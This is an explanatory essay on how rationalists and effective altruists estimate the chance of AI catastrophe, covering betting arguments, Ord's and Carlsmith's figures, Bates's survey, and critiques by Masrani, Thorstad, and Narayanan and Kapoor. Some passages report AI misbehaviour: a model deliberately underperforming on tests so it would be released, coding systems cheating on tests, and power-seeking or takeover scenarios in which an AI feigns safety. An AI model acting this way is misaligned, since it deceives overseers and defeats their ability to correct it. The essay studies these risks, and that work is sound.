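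Alexander also defends quoting experts' numbers. To him, "Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" is the same kind of statement as "climatologists believe global warming is real". It tells listeners that a knowledgeable person has found some arguments convincing, though it doesn't replace an argument. The comparison slightly overstates how informative AI forecasts are, since climatologists mostly agree with one another. When one expert says 2% and another says over 90%, listeners have to go back to the arguments.

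### The betting argument

An older argument aims to show that people's beliefs should follow the rules of probability. It uses a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens.

The argument treats a probability as a fair price. Someone who gives a Mars landing by 2050 a 45% chance should be equally willing to buy or sell, for $45, a ticket that pays $100 if the landing happens. If she also gives a 65% chance to no landing, she will pay $65 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't happen. The two tickets cost her $110 and exactly one of them will pay $100, so she loses $10 either way. If her figures were 45% and 40%, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for $85, and she would have to pay out $100. She can avoid a guaranteed loss only if her two figures add up to 100%.

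A bookmaker can exploit mistakes in the same way in longer chains of reasoning, which are common in forecasts about AI. Suppose a forecaster gives an even chance to AI surpassing people at most work this century. She thinks there is a 10% chance of a global catastrophe if it does, and none if it doesn't, yet she puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 8%, when her other figures imply 5%. The bookmaker can offer her three trades, each at a price she considers fair.

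| Trade | AI does not surpass people | AI surpasses people, no catastrophe | AI surpasses people, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys, for $8, a ticket paying $100 if there is a catastrophe | −$8 | −$8 | +$92 |
| She sells, for $10, a ticket paying $100 if there is a catastrophe, with a refund if AI does not surpass people | $0 | +$10 | −$90 |
| She sells, for $5, a ticket paying $10 if AI surpasses people | +$5 | −$5 | −$5 |
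| Total | −$3 | −$3 | −$3 |

Her certain loss of $3 matches the gap between 8% and 5%. She has learned that her numbers conflict, but not which one to change. She could prevent the loss by either cutting the 8% to 5% or raising the 10% to 16%.

A forecaster can also be safe from Dutch books and still be badly wrong. Suppose she gives rain a 90% chance every morning, and dry weather 10%. Her probabilities are coherent, but if it rains on only 30% of days, she will lose an average of $60 each time she pays $90 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian* questions putting coherence first, because it matters more that a reasoner gets closer to the truth as data come in and that events happen about as often as she predicts. Some statistical methods achieve both without being coherent. Coherent forecasters also always expect to be well calibrated, even when they are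 badly wrong.

The argument also doesn't prove that everyone must have a single probability. It assumes that a person will buy and sell at the same price, but someone could offer to buy the catastrophe ticket for $2 or less, sell it for $30 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. No bookmaker could guarantee her a loss with bets on that ticket. Her prices express a range from 2% to 30%, much as belief and plausibility do for the die.

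Rationalists answer that people who claim not to have a probability reveal one when they choose whether to bet. In the comments under *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one reader proposed a bet for observers in a separate world, who would survive whatever happened in this one. They would win a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spared everyone here and lose one cent if it didn't. The reader thought it absurd to refuse, and said that anyone who accepts has an implied probability. But accepting implies only that the chance of survival is above about one in a hundred billion. Narrowing that down takes many bets at less extreme odds, and the essay's author replied that they would become unwilling to bet as the odds got closer to even. A forced choice shows whether someone puts the chance above or below some threshold, which may be enough for a decision but is far less precise than a p(doom)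 of 7%.

### Does knowing nothing mean 50%?

Alexander says in the 2024 essay that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. He had earlier told Cowen much the same about the nonsense claim that "bloxors are greeblic".

The rule of giving 50% to any claim one knows nothing about fails by the standard of the betting argument. Suppose every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, flumish or drell. Someone who knows nothing else and gives each claim 50% will pay $50 for each of three tickets, one per claim, that pay $100 if the claim is true. Only one ticket will pay, so she will lose $50. She can avoid the loss by giving each claim one third instead of 50%, but that figure comes from the list of kinds rather than from her ignorance.

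With AI, nobody supplies the list of possible outcomes, so a forecaster who gives each outcome equal probability will get an answer that depends on how they divide them. Splitting survival into several kinds puts extinction below 50%, which was Alexander's own complaint about Cowen's scenarios. Listing extinction by disease, by war and by environmental ruin alongside a single survival outcome puts extinction at 75%.

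More careful mathematics doesn't remove the problem. *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a straight line drawn at random across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

- If someone picks the line's two ends at random on the edge, the chance is 1/3. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the third of the edge opposite.
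- If she picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle, the chance is 1/2, because the point must lie in the inner half of the radius.
- If she picks the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the chance is 1/4, because the midpoint must lie in an inner circle with a quarter of the area.

Each method treats all possibilities as equally likely, but the set of possibilities differs between methods. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the line is drawn.

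Alexander's own estimate doesn't depend on the 50% rule. He mainly uses the rule to argue, fairly, that anyone who finds 50% absurd must know something about AI after all. But the starting point matters when the evidence is thin. Evidence that favours extinction by a factor of three raises an estimate of 50% to 75%, but raises an estimate of 0.1% only to 0.3%.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think ignorance favours disaster

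Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, draw the opposite lesson from Cowen's premise. They can accept that nobody knows the details of a future with superhuman AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book argues that there is still "one easy call", that humans lose control by default. Similarly, an amateur playing the chess program Stockfish knows he will lose, even though he has no idea which moves will beat him.

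*The Problem*, MIRI's August 2025 introduction to its views, gives the reasoning in more detail. A system that can finish long, difficult projects has to keep working towards a result when obstacles come up, which is little more than what MIRI means by having a goal. Developers cannot write this goal into the system directly. They train the system until it behaves well, and it may end up with a different goal that happened to produce good behaviour in training. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced a species that loves junk food. Whatever the goal is, a system will usually achieve more of it with extra resources and without people who might switch it off. A much more capable system would therefore take what humans need to live, without any malice towards them.

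On this view, being unable to predict an AI's goal is not reassuring, because "most possible goals" would be very bad for humans. MIRI compares treating good and bad outcomes as equally likely to thinking you have a 50% chance of winning the lottery because you will either win or lose. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

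*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* generalises the point. Two people with very different p(doom)s may be equally unsure about the future but disagree about what happens by default. According to the post, things tend to fail by default when people try them for the first time, as with a rocket's test launch, or when a competent adversary is trying to break them. Doubts about a new rocket's engineering should therefore make anyone expect it to fail. Whether Cowen's uncertainty about the future is a reason for alarm or calm depends on whether building superhuman AI is more like launching a first rocket or adopting the printing press.

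MIRI's lottery comparison shows that the 50% rule is wrong, but it doesn't justify a probability of 90%. A lottery machine gives every ticket the same chance, and nothing similar picks an AI's goals. The share of possible goals that are safe for humans therefore depends on how someone lists the goals, just as the answer to Bertrand's puzzle depends on how someone draws the line. *Counting arguments in AI safety* adds a comparison with biology. Of all the DNA that could build an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but plenty of clever animals have legs because natural selection favoured them.

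Even when the number of acceptable goals is fixed, the chance that an AI ends up with one depends heavily on how training selects among goals. Suppose there are a million possible goals and humans could live with ten of them. If a goal were picked at random, the chance of getting one of the ten would be 1 in 100,000. If training makes each of the ten a thousand times as likely as any other goal, the chance rises to about 1%. If it makes them a hundred thousand times as likely, the chance is about 50%, and at ten million times it is about 99%.

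Readers of the essay replied that almost any reasonable list of goals would leave the friendly ones a tiny share. They are right that nobody should give even odds to an AI devoting itself to one particular unusual goal. But a tiny share of the possible goals can still be a likely outcome if training selects strongly for it. One defender of the counting argument gave illustrative figures in which a random network's chance of being friendly was astronomically small and training raised it to perhaps 50%. There is also good evidence that training selects strongly, because most of the ways a large network could fit its training examples would fail on new ones, yet trained networks usually do well on new ones. This isn't good evidence, however, that training selects for goals humans can live with.

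*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* criticises another step, in which MIRI starts with an AI that carries out some long, useful project, notes that it pursues goals, and then reasons about goal-pursuers in general. According to the paper, the mistake is to replace a specific description with a vaguer one. The same mistake could lead someone to conclude that a stranger probably has more than a million children, because the number of children is a whole number that a computer could store in 32 bits, and nearly all such numbers are above a million. An AI that builds a football stadium has to cope with unreliable suppliers and planning disputes, but it does not have to eliminate everyone who might get in its way.

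Commenters objected that a stadium is too easy an example, since people can already build one and check the result. They argued that an AI that wanted to maximise a stadium's income indefinitely would have a reason to take over a great deal. The author replied that this assumes the AI has such a goal, when we know only that it builds stadiums. The author had used AI coding systems a lot and had seen reports of them cheating on tests, but had never seen one try to talk users into easier requirements. The author wrote this when Claude 4 was new, well before the hacks of 2026.

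Unlike someone who merely lists scenarios, Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason why many different goals would lead to the same bad end, so they partly escape the problem of division. But their 90% estimate rests on the claim that developers can't steer training well enough, and people can only settle that by studying how training works. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the two for offering no theory that data could refute.

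### The critical rationalist objection

Despite their name, critical rationalists are among the rationalists' firmest opponents. They follow Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then look for errors in them. Masrani argued their case in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, part of an exchange with Mauricio, who defended the use of probabilities. Masrani researches Bayesian methods in machine learning and accepts them as statistics, but he objects to probabilities that are not constrained by real or simulated data.

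Masrani objects to a passage in which the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the expert community's view that AI has roughly an even chance of outperforming humans at almost every task within the coming century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too, and that the chance is 0.00001%. A third expert then shouts that the chance is a thousand times greater than a half. Nobody learns anything from this exchange, because nobody has offered an argument the others could criticise.

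The parody is a little unfair to Ord. The shouting expert would have to pay $50,000 for a ticket worth at most $100, so the betting argument rules out his number. A view that many experts share is also at least weak evidence, unlike a number invented to win an argument. But Masrani is right that the experts' agreement is only as reliable as their means of knowing, and that 0.00001% and 50% are equally coherent.

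Masrani also denies that people need probabilities to make decisions. In an older piece that he quotes, Alexander imagined a president who learns that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president would put the military on alert but not the banana plantations, and Alexander took this to imply a judgment about whether an attack or a request for bananas is more likely. Masrani says the president would think of options, criticise them and keep the one that survived. Nobody can say what alerting the plantations would achieve, so the president would reject that option. This method also encourages people to look for new options. When a friend asked Masrani whether to quit a job, he suggested going part-time or taking leave instead of comparing the expected values of quitting and staying. He came to care about the danger from AI in the same way, after Yudkowsky, Alexander and others successfully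 criticised his first decision, which was to do nothing.

It is good advice, but criticizing options still requires some sense of what is likely. The president could object to a military alert because the aliens might take it as a threat, or to staying unprepared because they might attack. To choose, he has to judge which danger is more serious. As Masrani would point out, he can do that without a percentage, but he still has to compare likelihoods, which is most of what Alexander was claiming.

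Popper's followers also use his point, which Cowen borrowed, that nobody can predict discoveries, because anyone who knew today what scientists will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery. Whether advanced AI turns out to be safe depends partly on discoveries about how to control it, so the argument seems to rule out predicting that too. But it only rules out predicting what a discovery will be, not that there will be one. A doctor can reasonably expect better cancer treatments in twenty years without knowing what they are. She relies on a long record of progress against cancer, but there is no such record for controlling machines cleverer than their makers.

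The critical rationalists' best point concerns calibration. Masrani accepts that superforecasters beat others on short-range questions, and thinks they do it by constantly correcting their own errors, but he doesn't accept that their success justifies putting a number on AI risk. The Violet Hour, a more sympathetic critic, argues in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* that to justify one we would need to know that forecasters are well calibrated on near events, understand which habits of thought make them so, and have reason to believe that distant events work in a similar way. The Violet Hour doesn't see such a reason for forecasts of when AI will match humans.

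The Violet Hour also compares the forecaster to someone at a poker table. She does well to calculate the odds of her opponent's hand if she knows the game, but if she has never heard of cards, she should first find out what everyone is doing. Proofs that ideal reasoners use probabilities assume that those reasoners already know every way the world could be, and nobody has that knowledge about advanced AI.

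Defenders of stating probabilities reasonably reply that people are already making decisions about AI, mostly by roughly weighing stakes and chances, and that putting a number on the chances exposes that weighing to criticism. Critical rationalists ought to welcome this, since "20%" is easier to criticize than "a real possibility". Probabilities can also complement explanations. In their notes, Chugg and Masrani quote the forecaster Michael Story, who argues that officials facing a new disease want to know how it will spread and what they can do about it, not just the likely number of cases. Officials do need that explanation, but they also need an estimate of cases to decide how many hospital beds to prepare.

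### From 2% to over 90%

People who agree that probabilities should be stated still disagree about what they are. In a list that the SSC Podcast (2023) carried that March, Alexander listed estimates of 2% from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, 3% from the philosopher William MacAskill, 10 to 20% from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, 35% from the forecaster Eli Lifland and over 90% from Yudkowsky. In terms of odds, the highest estimate is more than 400 times the lowest. Alexander's own estimate was 33%, though he admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify.

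Some people in the rationalist community distrust its highest estimates. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) was uneasy about figures such as 80% by 2070. He suspected that people find and spread arguments for doom more readily than arguments against it, and that long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts should make everyone less certain. He still thought the risk was important.

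Very low estimates also deserve suspicion. In an earlier essay on his previous blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander reported experiments in which people answered true-or-false trivia questions. Those who said they were 99% sure were wrong about 20% of the time, and those who claimed a one-in-a-million chance of error were wrong about 5% of the time. These results should worry anyone who says AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Trivia isn't a perfect guide, though, because people can be right to make such low estimates, as when they give a lottery ticket a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

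Individual estimates can also change a lot in a short time. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* (Robins, 2026) revises an estimate of 3.38% from just over a year earlier. To reach the earlier figure, Robins had assigned probabilities to eleven claims, which together implied about 37.5%. That seemed far too high to him, so he lowered it to account for biases and other things the calculation had missed. This adjustment divided the odds by about 17, so it affected the result far more than a figure given to two decimal places suggests.

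Alexander's own figure for AI destroying humanity had fallen to 20% by 2024, and he repeated it in more detail in June 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs people can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. He would say 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary business incentives encourage. If humanity survives, he sees a 30% chance that its potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, for example by a regime with abhorrent values. Both outcomes are existential catastrophes under the usual definition, and together they come to 44% (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%). A reader who knows only that Alexander's p(doom) is 20% could easily miss more than half of the risk he estimates. *Varieties of doom* reports that its author used to tell people 12%, but found that "doom" covered too many different things to match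 any specific belief.

Alexander also gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before it is too late. He says this should lower his 20%, perhaps to 12%, but he leaves it unchanged, partly because pauses are more likely in worlds that would have been fine anyway and partly because a pause may only postpone the danger. He thinks his real figure is a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below it when he accounts for the possibility of one, but he rounds both to 20% because people get angry at numbers like 18%. In 2024, he had defended forecasters who say 23% instead of 20%, arguing that the extra digit carries information. He concedes that he may have grown too attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low.

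## How effective altruists build and use their estimates

Alexander can round his p(doom) to 20% because he is mostly stating an opinion. Effective altruists, whose movement overlaps heavily with the rationalists, want a number that helps them decide how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. They compare causes as different as malaria and AI by estimating the expected value of working on each, so they can't include a cause without assigning it a probability.

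Suppose a charity that hands out mosquito nets saves one life for every $5,000, or 200 lives per $1 million. Suppose also that AI carries a 10% risk of killing all 8.2 billion people, and that a $1 billion research programme would remove a hundredth of that risk. The programme would save 8.2 million lives in expectation, or 8,200 per $1 million, about forty times as many as the nets. If the risk were only 0.1%, the programme would save 82 lives per $1 million, and the nets would be the better buy. The two are equally cost-effective at a risk of about 0.24%, so a donor who knows only that the risk is real can't tell which to choose.

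The result also depends on how much of the risk the programme removes. If it removed a ten-thousandth instead of a hundredth, the nets would be the better choice even if the risk were 10%. People argue much less about this fraction than about p(doom), though it matters just as much and is usually based on even less evidence.

### Ord's one in ten

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 from climate change, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with ours. His total for all existential risks was 1 in 6, which 80,000 Hours quoted when introducing the book in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. In *Critical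 Review of The Precipice*, James Fodor criticised that total and pointed out that AI accounts for about ten of its seventeen percentage points. A reader who rejects the AI estimate therefore rejects more than half of Ord's total.

Ord started from an even chance that AI will outperform people at almost everything this century, the estimate Masrani parodied. He put the chance of catastrophe at about one in five if that happens, which makes the overall chance about one in ten. He meant this only as an order of magnitude and said it could easily be three times too high or too low, a range of about 3% to 30%. He also admitted that the case for AI risk was the most speculative of any major risk in his book.

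Ord argued that someone who put the risk at 1 in 100 would not be so far from his own estimate of 1 in 10. The odds differ by a factor of eleven, and it doesn't take much evidence to move a person that far. The difference matters more when deciding how to spend money. In the comparison with mosquito nets, lowering the estimated risk from 10% to 1% cuts the lives saved per $1 million from 8,200 to 820. AI research would still save about four times as many lives as the nets, but a research programme less than a quarter as effective would now save fewer.

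In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed his estimates in February 2024 and said that none of them had "moved that far". He thought some developments had lowered the risk from AI and others had raised it. The leading systems of 2019 were trained to win games and had no information about human values, whereas language models were trained on a vast amount of text about those values and were not inherently agents, meaning systems that act in pursuit of goals. Governments had also begun to take the danger seriously, but the risk had grown because the largest technology companies were now racing one another.

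By November 2025 he was less reassured about the language models. In the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he said that newer training methods had made them behave like agents again. He described tests in which a model reasoned that it should deliberately do badly, because it had learned that a high score would stop its developer from releasing it. He called the case for existential risk "certainly less speculative now", but added that some able people in AI still thought it overblown.

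Ord's views on timing have moved further from the assumptions of his book. In July 2026 he told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of science. Someone with that median should put the chance of such AI this century well above one in two. Raising the book's one in two to nine in ten, while keeping the one in five, would increase his 10% to 18%. But Ord may also have changed his mind about the one in five, so the 18% shows only how much his old method depends on its first input.

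### Carlsmith's six steps

Ord's one in five covers everything that could happen between the arrival of very capable AI and the loss of humanity's future. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to break this period into parts that people could argue about separately. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes. He asked how likely AI systems were to take control from humanity by 2070. The systems he considered can beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and they can make plans and understand how having power over people would help carry them out.

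Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns of the table show how the total changes when each of the first five figures is ten percentage points lower or higher.

| Step | His figure | Product so far | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 70% | 90% |
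| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 30% | 50% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% | 55% | 75% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 30% | 50% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 95% |
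| **Total** | **5.1%** | | **1.8%** | **12.0%** |

The low figures at steps 3 and 5 lower the total most. At step 3, Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to make a system that would never seek power, because developers select for good behaviour without directly controlling the system's goals. But a system only has to be safe in the situations it meets. Training against visible power-seeking might help a lot with that, and testing should catch many failures. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but he considered that a fairly specific behaviour and wasn't sure how common it would be.

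He gave step 4 a higher figure because that step assumes unsafe systems are both tempting and easier to make than safe ones, and he expected the least careful companies or countries to use them. He didn't go higher still because smaller accidents might come first and make people wary. At step 5 he stressed that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than losing control of the world. After a disaster on that scale, governments might ban some kinds of system.

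In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without saying which steps had changed. Small increases would have been enough, since six steps of 61% each multiply to about 5%, and six steps of 68% each to about 10%. When he tried low and high values for every step, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He still thought numbers were better than a phrase such as "significant risk", for much the same reasons as Alexander.

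### Too many steps, or too few

Yudkowsky thinks people can get a low probability for almost anything by splitting it into enough steps. He calls this the multiple stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to become the Republican nominee. Silver reasoned that an even chance at each stage came to about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

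People can make this error because they find it hard to properly imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step's chance rises to 82%. If the second also happens, the third's chance rises to 89%. The correct total is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

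People also hesitate to call anything more than about 90% likely. If they give 90% to each step required for a catastrophe, the combined probability is 53% for six steps and 28% for twelve, even if every step is practically certain. The direction of the bias depends on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to survival. If humanity's survival requires six things to go right, and each is given a 90% chance, the estimated risk is 47%.

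Carlsmith knew about these problems and repeated the exercise with only three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. He conceded that this was a weak check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. One reader who commented on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought that even 6% or 7% showed far too much confidence in a good outcome, and expected catastrophe unless there were "exciting surprises". Rearranging the steps won't resolve this disagreement, because Carlsmith and the reader differ on what to expect by default, as do people who compare AI to a first rocket and people who compare it to the printing press.

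An estimate can also be too high because it leaves out a step. Step 5 might require that governments fail to shut the systems down, that no other AI systems help defend people, and that the systems that take over keep power permanently. Someone who gave each of these 60% would put the step at 22% instead of 40%, and the total would fall to 2.8%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which adapts Carlsmith's argument, lists a separate precondition that some AI systems know they are AI systems and can tell training from real use. A reader who gave that 80%, and hadn't already allowed for it elsewhere, would cut the total by a fifth. Carlsmith was similarly uneasy about his whole scenario because it felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

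Leaving out whole routes to catastrophe makes the figure too low. Carlsmith excluded disasters in which people use AI to seize power, along with anything after 2070. In the 2025 podcast, Ord also described terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and an economy in which AI systems slowly gain most of the money and then most of the power. For estimating the total risk from AI, these omissions probably matter more than how finely Carlsmith divided his one route. Carlsmith also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it, which could make his figure too high.

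### The mean and the typical value

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, accepted the six-step structure but thought people were misreading its result. He wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% once advanced AI exists. Bates surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, about each step. Their average answers multiply to 18.7%, close to their average of 23.2% when he asked for the total directly. But his headline estimate was 1.6%, and he concluded that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

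The mean of a risk estimate can be far above its median. For example, a catastrophe might require two steps, and a forecaster might think the real chance of each is equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 100%, regardless of the chance of the other. There are then nine equally likely combinations. One gives a risk of 0.01%, two give 0.1%, three give 1%, two give 10%, and one gives 100%. The median is 1%, but the mean is 13.7%, and about four-fifths of that mean comes from the one combination in which both steps are certain. More steps widen the gap, because the product is high only if every value is high, and a single low value is enough to make it low.

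Bates combined his respondents' answers into a large number of artificial forecasts and summarised them with the geometric mean of their odds, an average that stays close to the typical value. He took the method from Ord, Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler, who had used it to argue that an empty galaxy should surprise nobody, even if the average estimate of the number of alien civilisations is large.

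Readers replied that the ordinary mean is the right figure for making decisions. The forecaster in the example should value a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe at $13.70. If she sold it for $1 because the typical risk is 1%, she would expect to lose $12.70. Spending on prevention should be valued the same way, because most of its benefit comes from the few cases where the danger is great. The ordinary mean of Bates's artificial forecasts is just under 10%, about six times his headline figure.

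The reply succeeds where the spread represents one person's uncertainty about the world, but it is less decisive where the spread comes from different people's opinions. If three experts say 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, it may be sensible to settle near 1 in 100, so that the most worried expert doesn't decide the answer alone. Bates's data came from different people's opinions, but his simulation treated them partly as one person's uncertainty, so it is debatable what his average should represent.

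Bates's advice about research doesn't depend on the choice of average. If the forecaster with two uncertain steps learned that one of them had only a 1% chance, her mean would drop from 13.7% to 0.37%, while learning that it was certain would raise her mean to 37%. Bates therefore wanted funders to spend less on predicting when AI will arrive and more on finding out whether it will be easy to align. He still took a risk of 1.6% seriously, and said he would have to think very hard about donating bone marrow to a stranger if the operation had that chance of killing him.

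### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks effective altruists overestimate both the risk and the value of reducing it. On his blog, Reflective Altruism, he has argued that their figures rest on very little evidence. He examined Carlsmith's report at length and objected that, at the crucial point, it shows mainly that power would be useful to AI systems with many different goals. Carlsmith's conclusion also requires those systems to seek power on a scale that disempowers humanity. The tests that Ord described in 2025 add to the evidence for deception, but they provide little evidence about whether a system would seek power on that scale, or succeed.

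Thorstad has also remarked that effective altruists tend to worry most about the dangers that are hardest to study. This pattern could arise even if everyone reasons well. Suppose people give each of several unfamiliar dangers a 10% chance of ending civilisation, and careful study of each has a 90% chance of lowering the figure to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%. The initial 10% is consistent with these odds, since it is the average of the two possible results, weighted by their probability. Once scientists have studied the dangers they can, most of those will have dropped to 1%, while the ones they can't study will still be at 10%. So a high figure for AI may partly reflect how little anyone can find out about it. That isn't a reason to lower the figure unless the starting estimate was too high, as Thorstad suspects.

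His other argument accepts the high estimates and turns them against the people who make them. Assume that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At Ord's overall risk of 1 in 6, this comes to five centuries' worth of value. If someone lowers this century's risk r by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, which includes the value v of this century and everything expected after it, so the gain is f × r × v/r = f × v.

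People who escape extinction this century will face the same danger in the next century and every one after it, so removing all of this century's risk is worth one extra century, whether the risk was 1 in 6 or 1 in 1,000. Removing a single percentage point is worth less when the risk is high. It gains half a century's value if the risk is 2% per century, but only 6% of a century's value if the risk is 1 in 6.

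Pessimists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Ord hopes humanity will reach "existential security", where the risk is low and stays low. If the risk falls to 1 in 1,000 per century after this one, humanity can expect about a thousand more centuries if it survives this century, so removing a 1 in 6 risk now gains about 167 expected centuries. Thorstad answers that the fall would have to be steep and come soon, and that nobody has given a strong reason to expect it. If later risk only halves, to 1 in 12 per century, removing the present risk gains about two expected centuries.

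AI may be a better candidate for a temporary danger than war or disease. MIRI and many others think that whether humanity keeps control or hands it over will be settled once, when the first superhuman systems arrive. If that goes well, the systems might also help against other threats. But this is another long-range forecast, and the astronomical value of reducing AI risk depends on it as much as on any p(doom). Thorstad's argument does not weaken the more modest case, because the comparison with mosquito nets included only people now alive, and one extra century covers their lives.

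### Pascal's wager

Critics often compare arguments from astronomical value to Blaise Pascal's wager, which holds that people should live as if God exists because an infinite reward outweighs any earthly loss, however unlikely the reward. A large enough future population can likewise outweigh a tiny probability. If the future could hold 10 quadrillion people, a $1 million donation with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction saves 10,000 lives in expectation, fifty times as many as the nets. If an opponent argues that the chance is a hundred times smaller, the donor can restore the result by assuming a population a hundred times larger. Critics conclude that anyone who follows expected value will end up deferring to whoever describes the largest stakes.

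Philosophers have proposed ignoring very small probabilities or capping how much value an outcome can have, but each remedy has awkward consequences. (How to decide when the probabilities are only ranges, or when nobody can foresee an action's remote effects, is a separate problem.) Effective altruists mostly reply that AI doesn't raise the difficulty, because the probabilities aren't tiny. Ord estimates 10% and Carlsmith more than 10%, and median answers in large surveys of AI researchers are at least a few percent. Even Bates's estimate is 1.6%, or about 1 in 60. With probabilities this high, the lives of people already born may be enough to justify the spending.

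The reply is good as far as the danger is concerned, but a donor also has to ask how much difference her money makes. In the comparison with the nets, $1 million lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. A thousand such donors would pay for the whole programme and lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Each donor's share sounds Pascalian, but the shares add up, as small donations to cancer research do, whereas a promise of heaven doesn't become more likely when more people bet on it.

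The reply also depends on the estimates being roughly right, so it can't reassure anyone who shares Thorstad's doubts about them. If the risk is one in a million, the $1 billion programme would save 82 people now alive, for about $12 million each. Anyone who would still put AI ahead of malaria at that price is relying on the quadrillions of people who might live later, so the comparison with Pascal is fair in their case.

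## The view that these probabilities should not guide policy

In July 2024, Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no published estimate of extinction risk from AI is justified well enough for governments to act on. A donor who believes the risk is 10% can pay for AI research without persuading anyone else, but they think a government owes people a better reason for the figure, because acting on it means spending citizens' money and possibly restricting what some of them can do.

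Unlike Masrani, they don't object to such probabilities in principle. They largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't mind academics forecasting extinction or companies using the results. If they offered odds on the Kentucky Derby, they write, they wouldn't owe anyone a reason, because people would be free to decline the bet, whereas people can't opt out of a law. They hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, a requirement philosophers call public justification.

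Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a restriction on open models, AI systems that anyone can download and run. The restriction would fall hardest on the people and companies that benefit from these models, and a government would have to explain to them why a speculative danger is worth the sacrifice. A percentage alone would not be an adequate explanation. If the two announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence.

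### Three ways to defend a number

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to persuade someone who doubts an estimate. One is to point to past frequencies, as insurers do. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for business. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, because we can't tell from past disasters whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

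A forecaster can also reason from a theory that both sides trust. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and only the jewel's location is uncertain. Asteroid forecasts similarly rely on physics. For AI, researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the brain and making further assumptions about the brain. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

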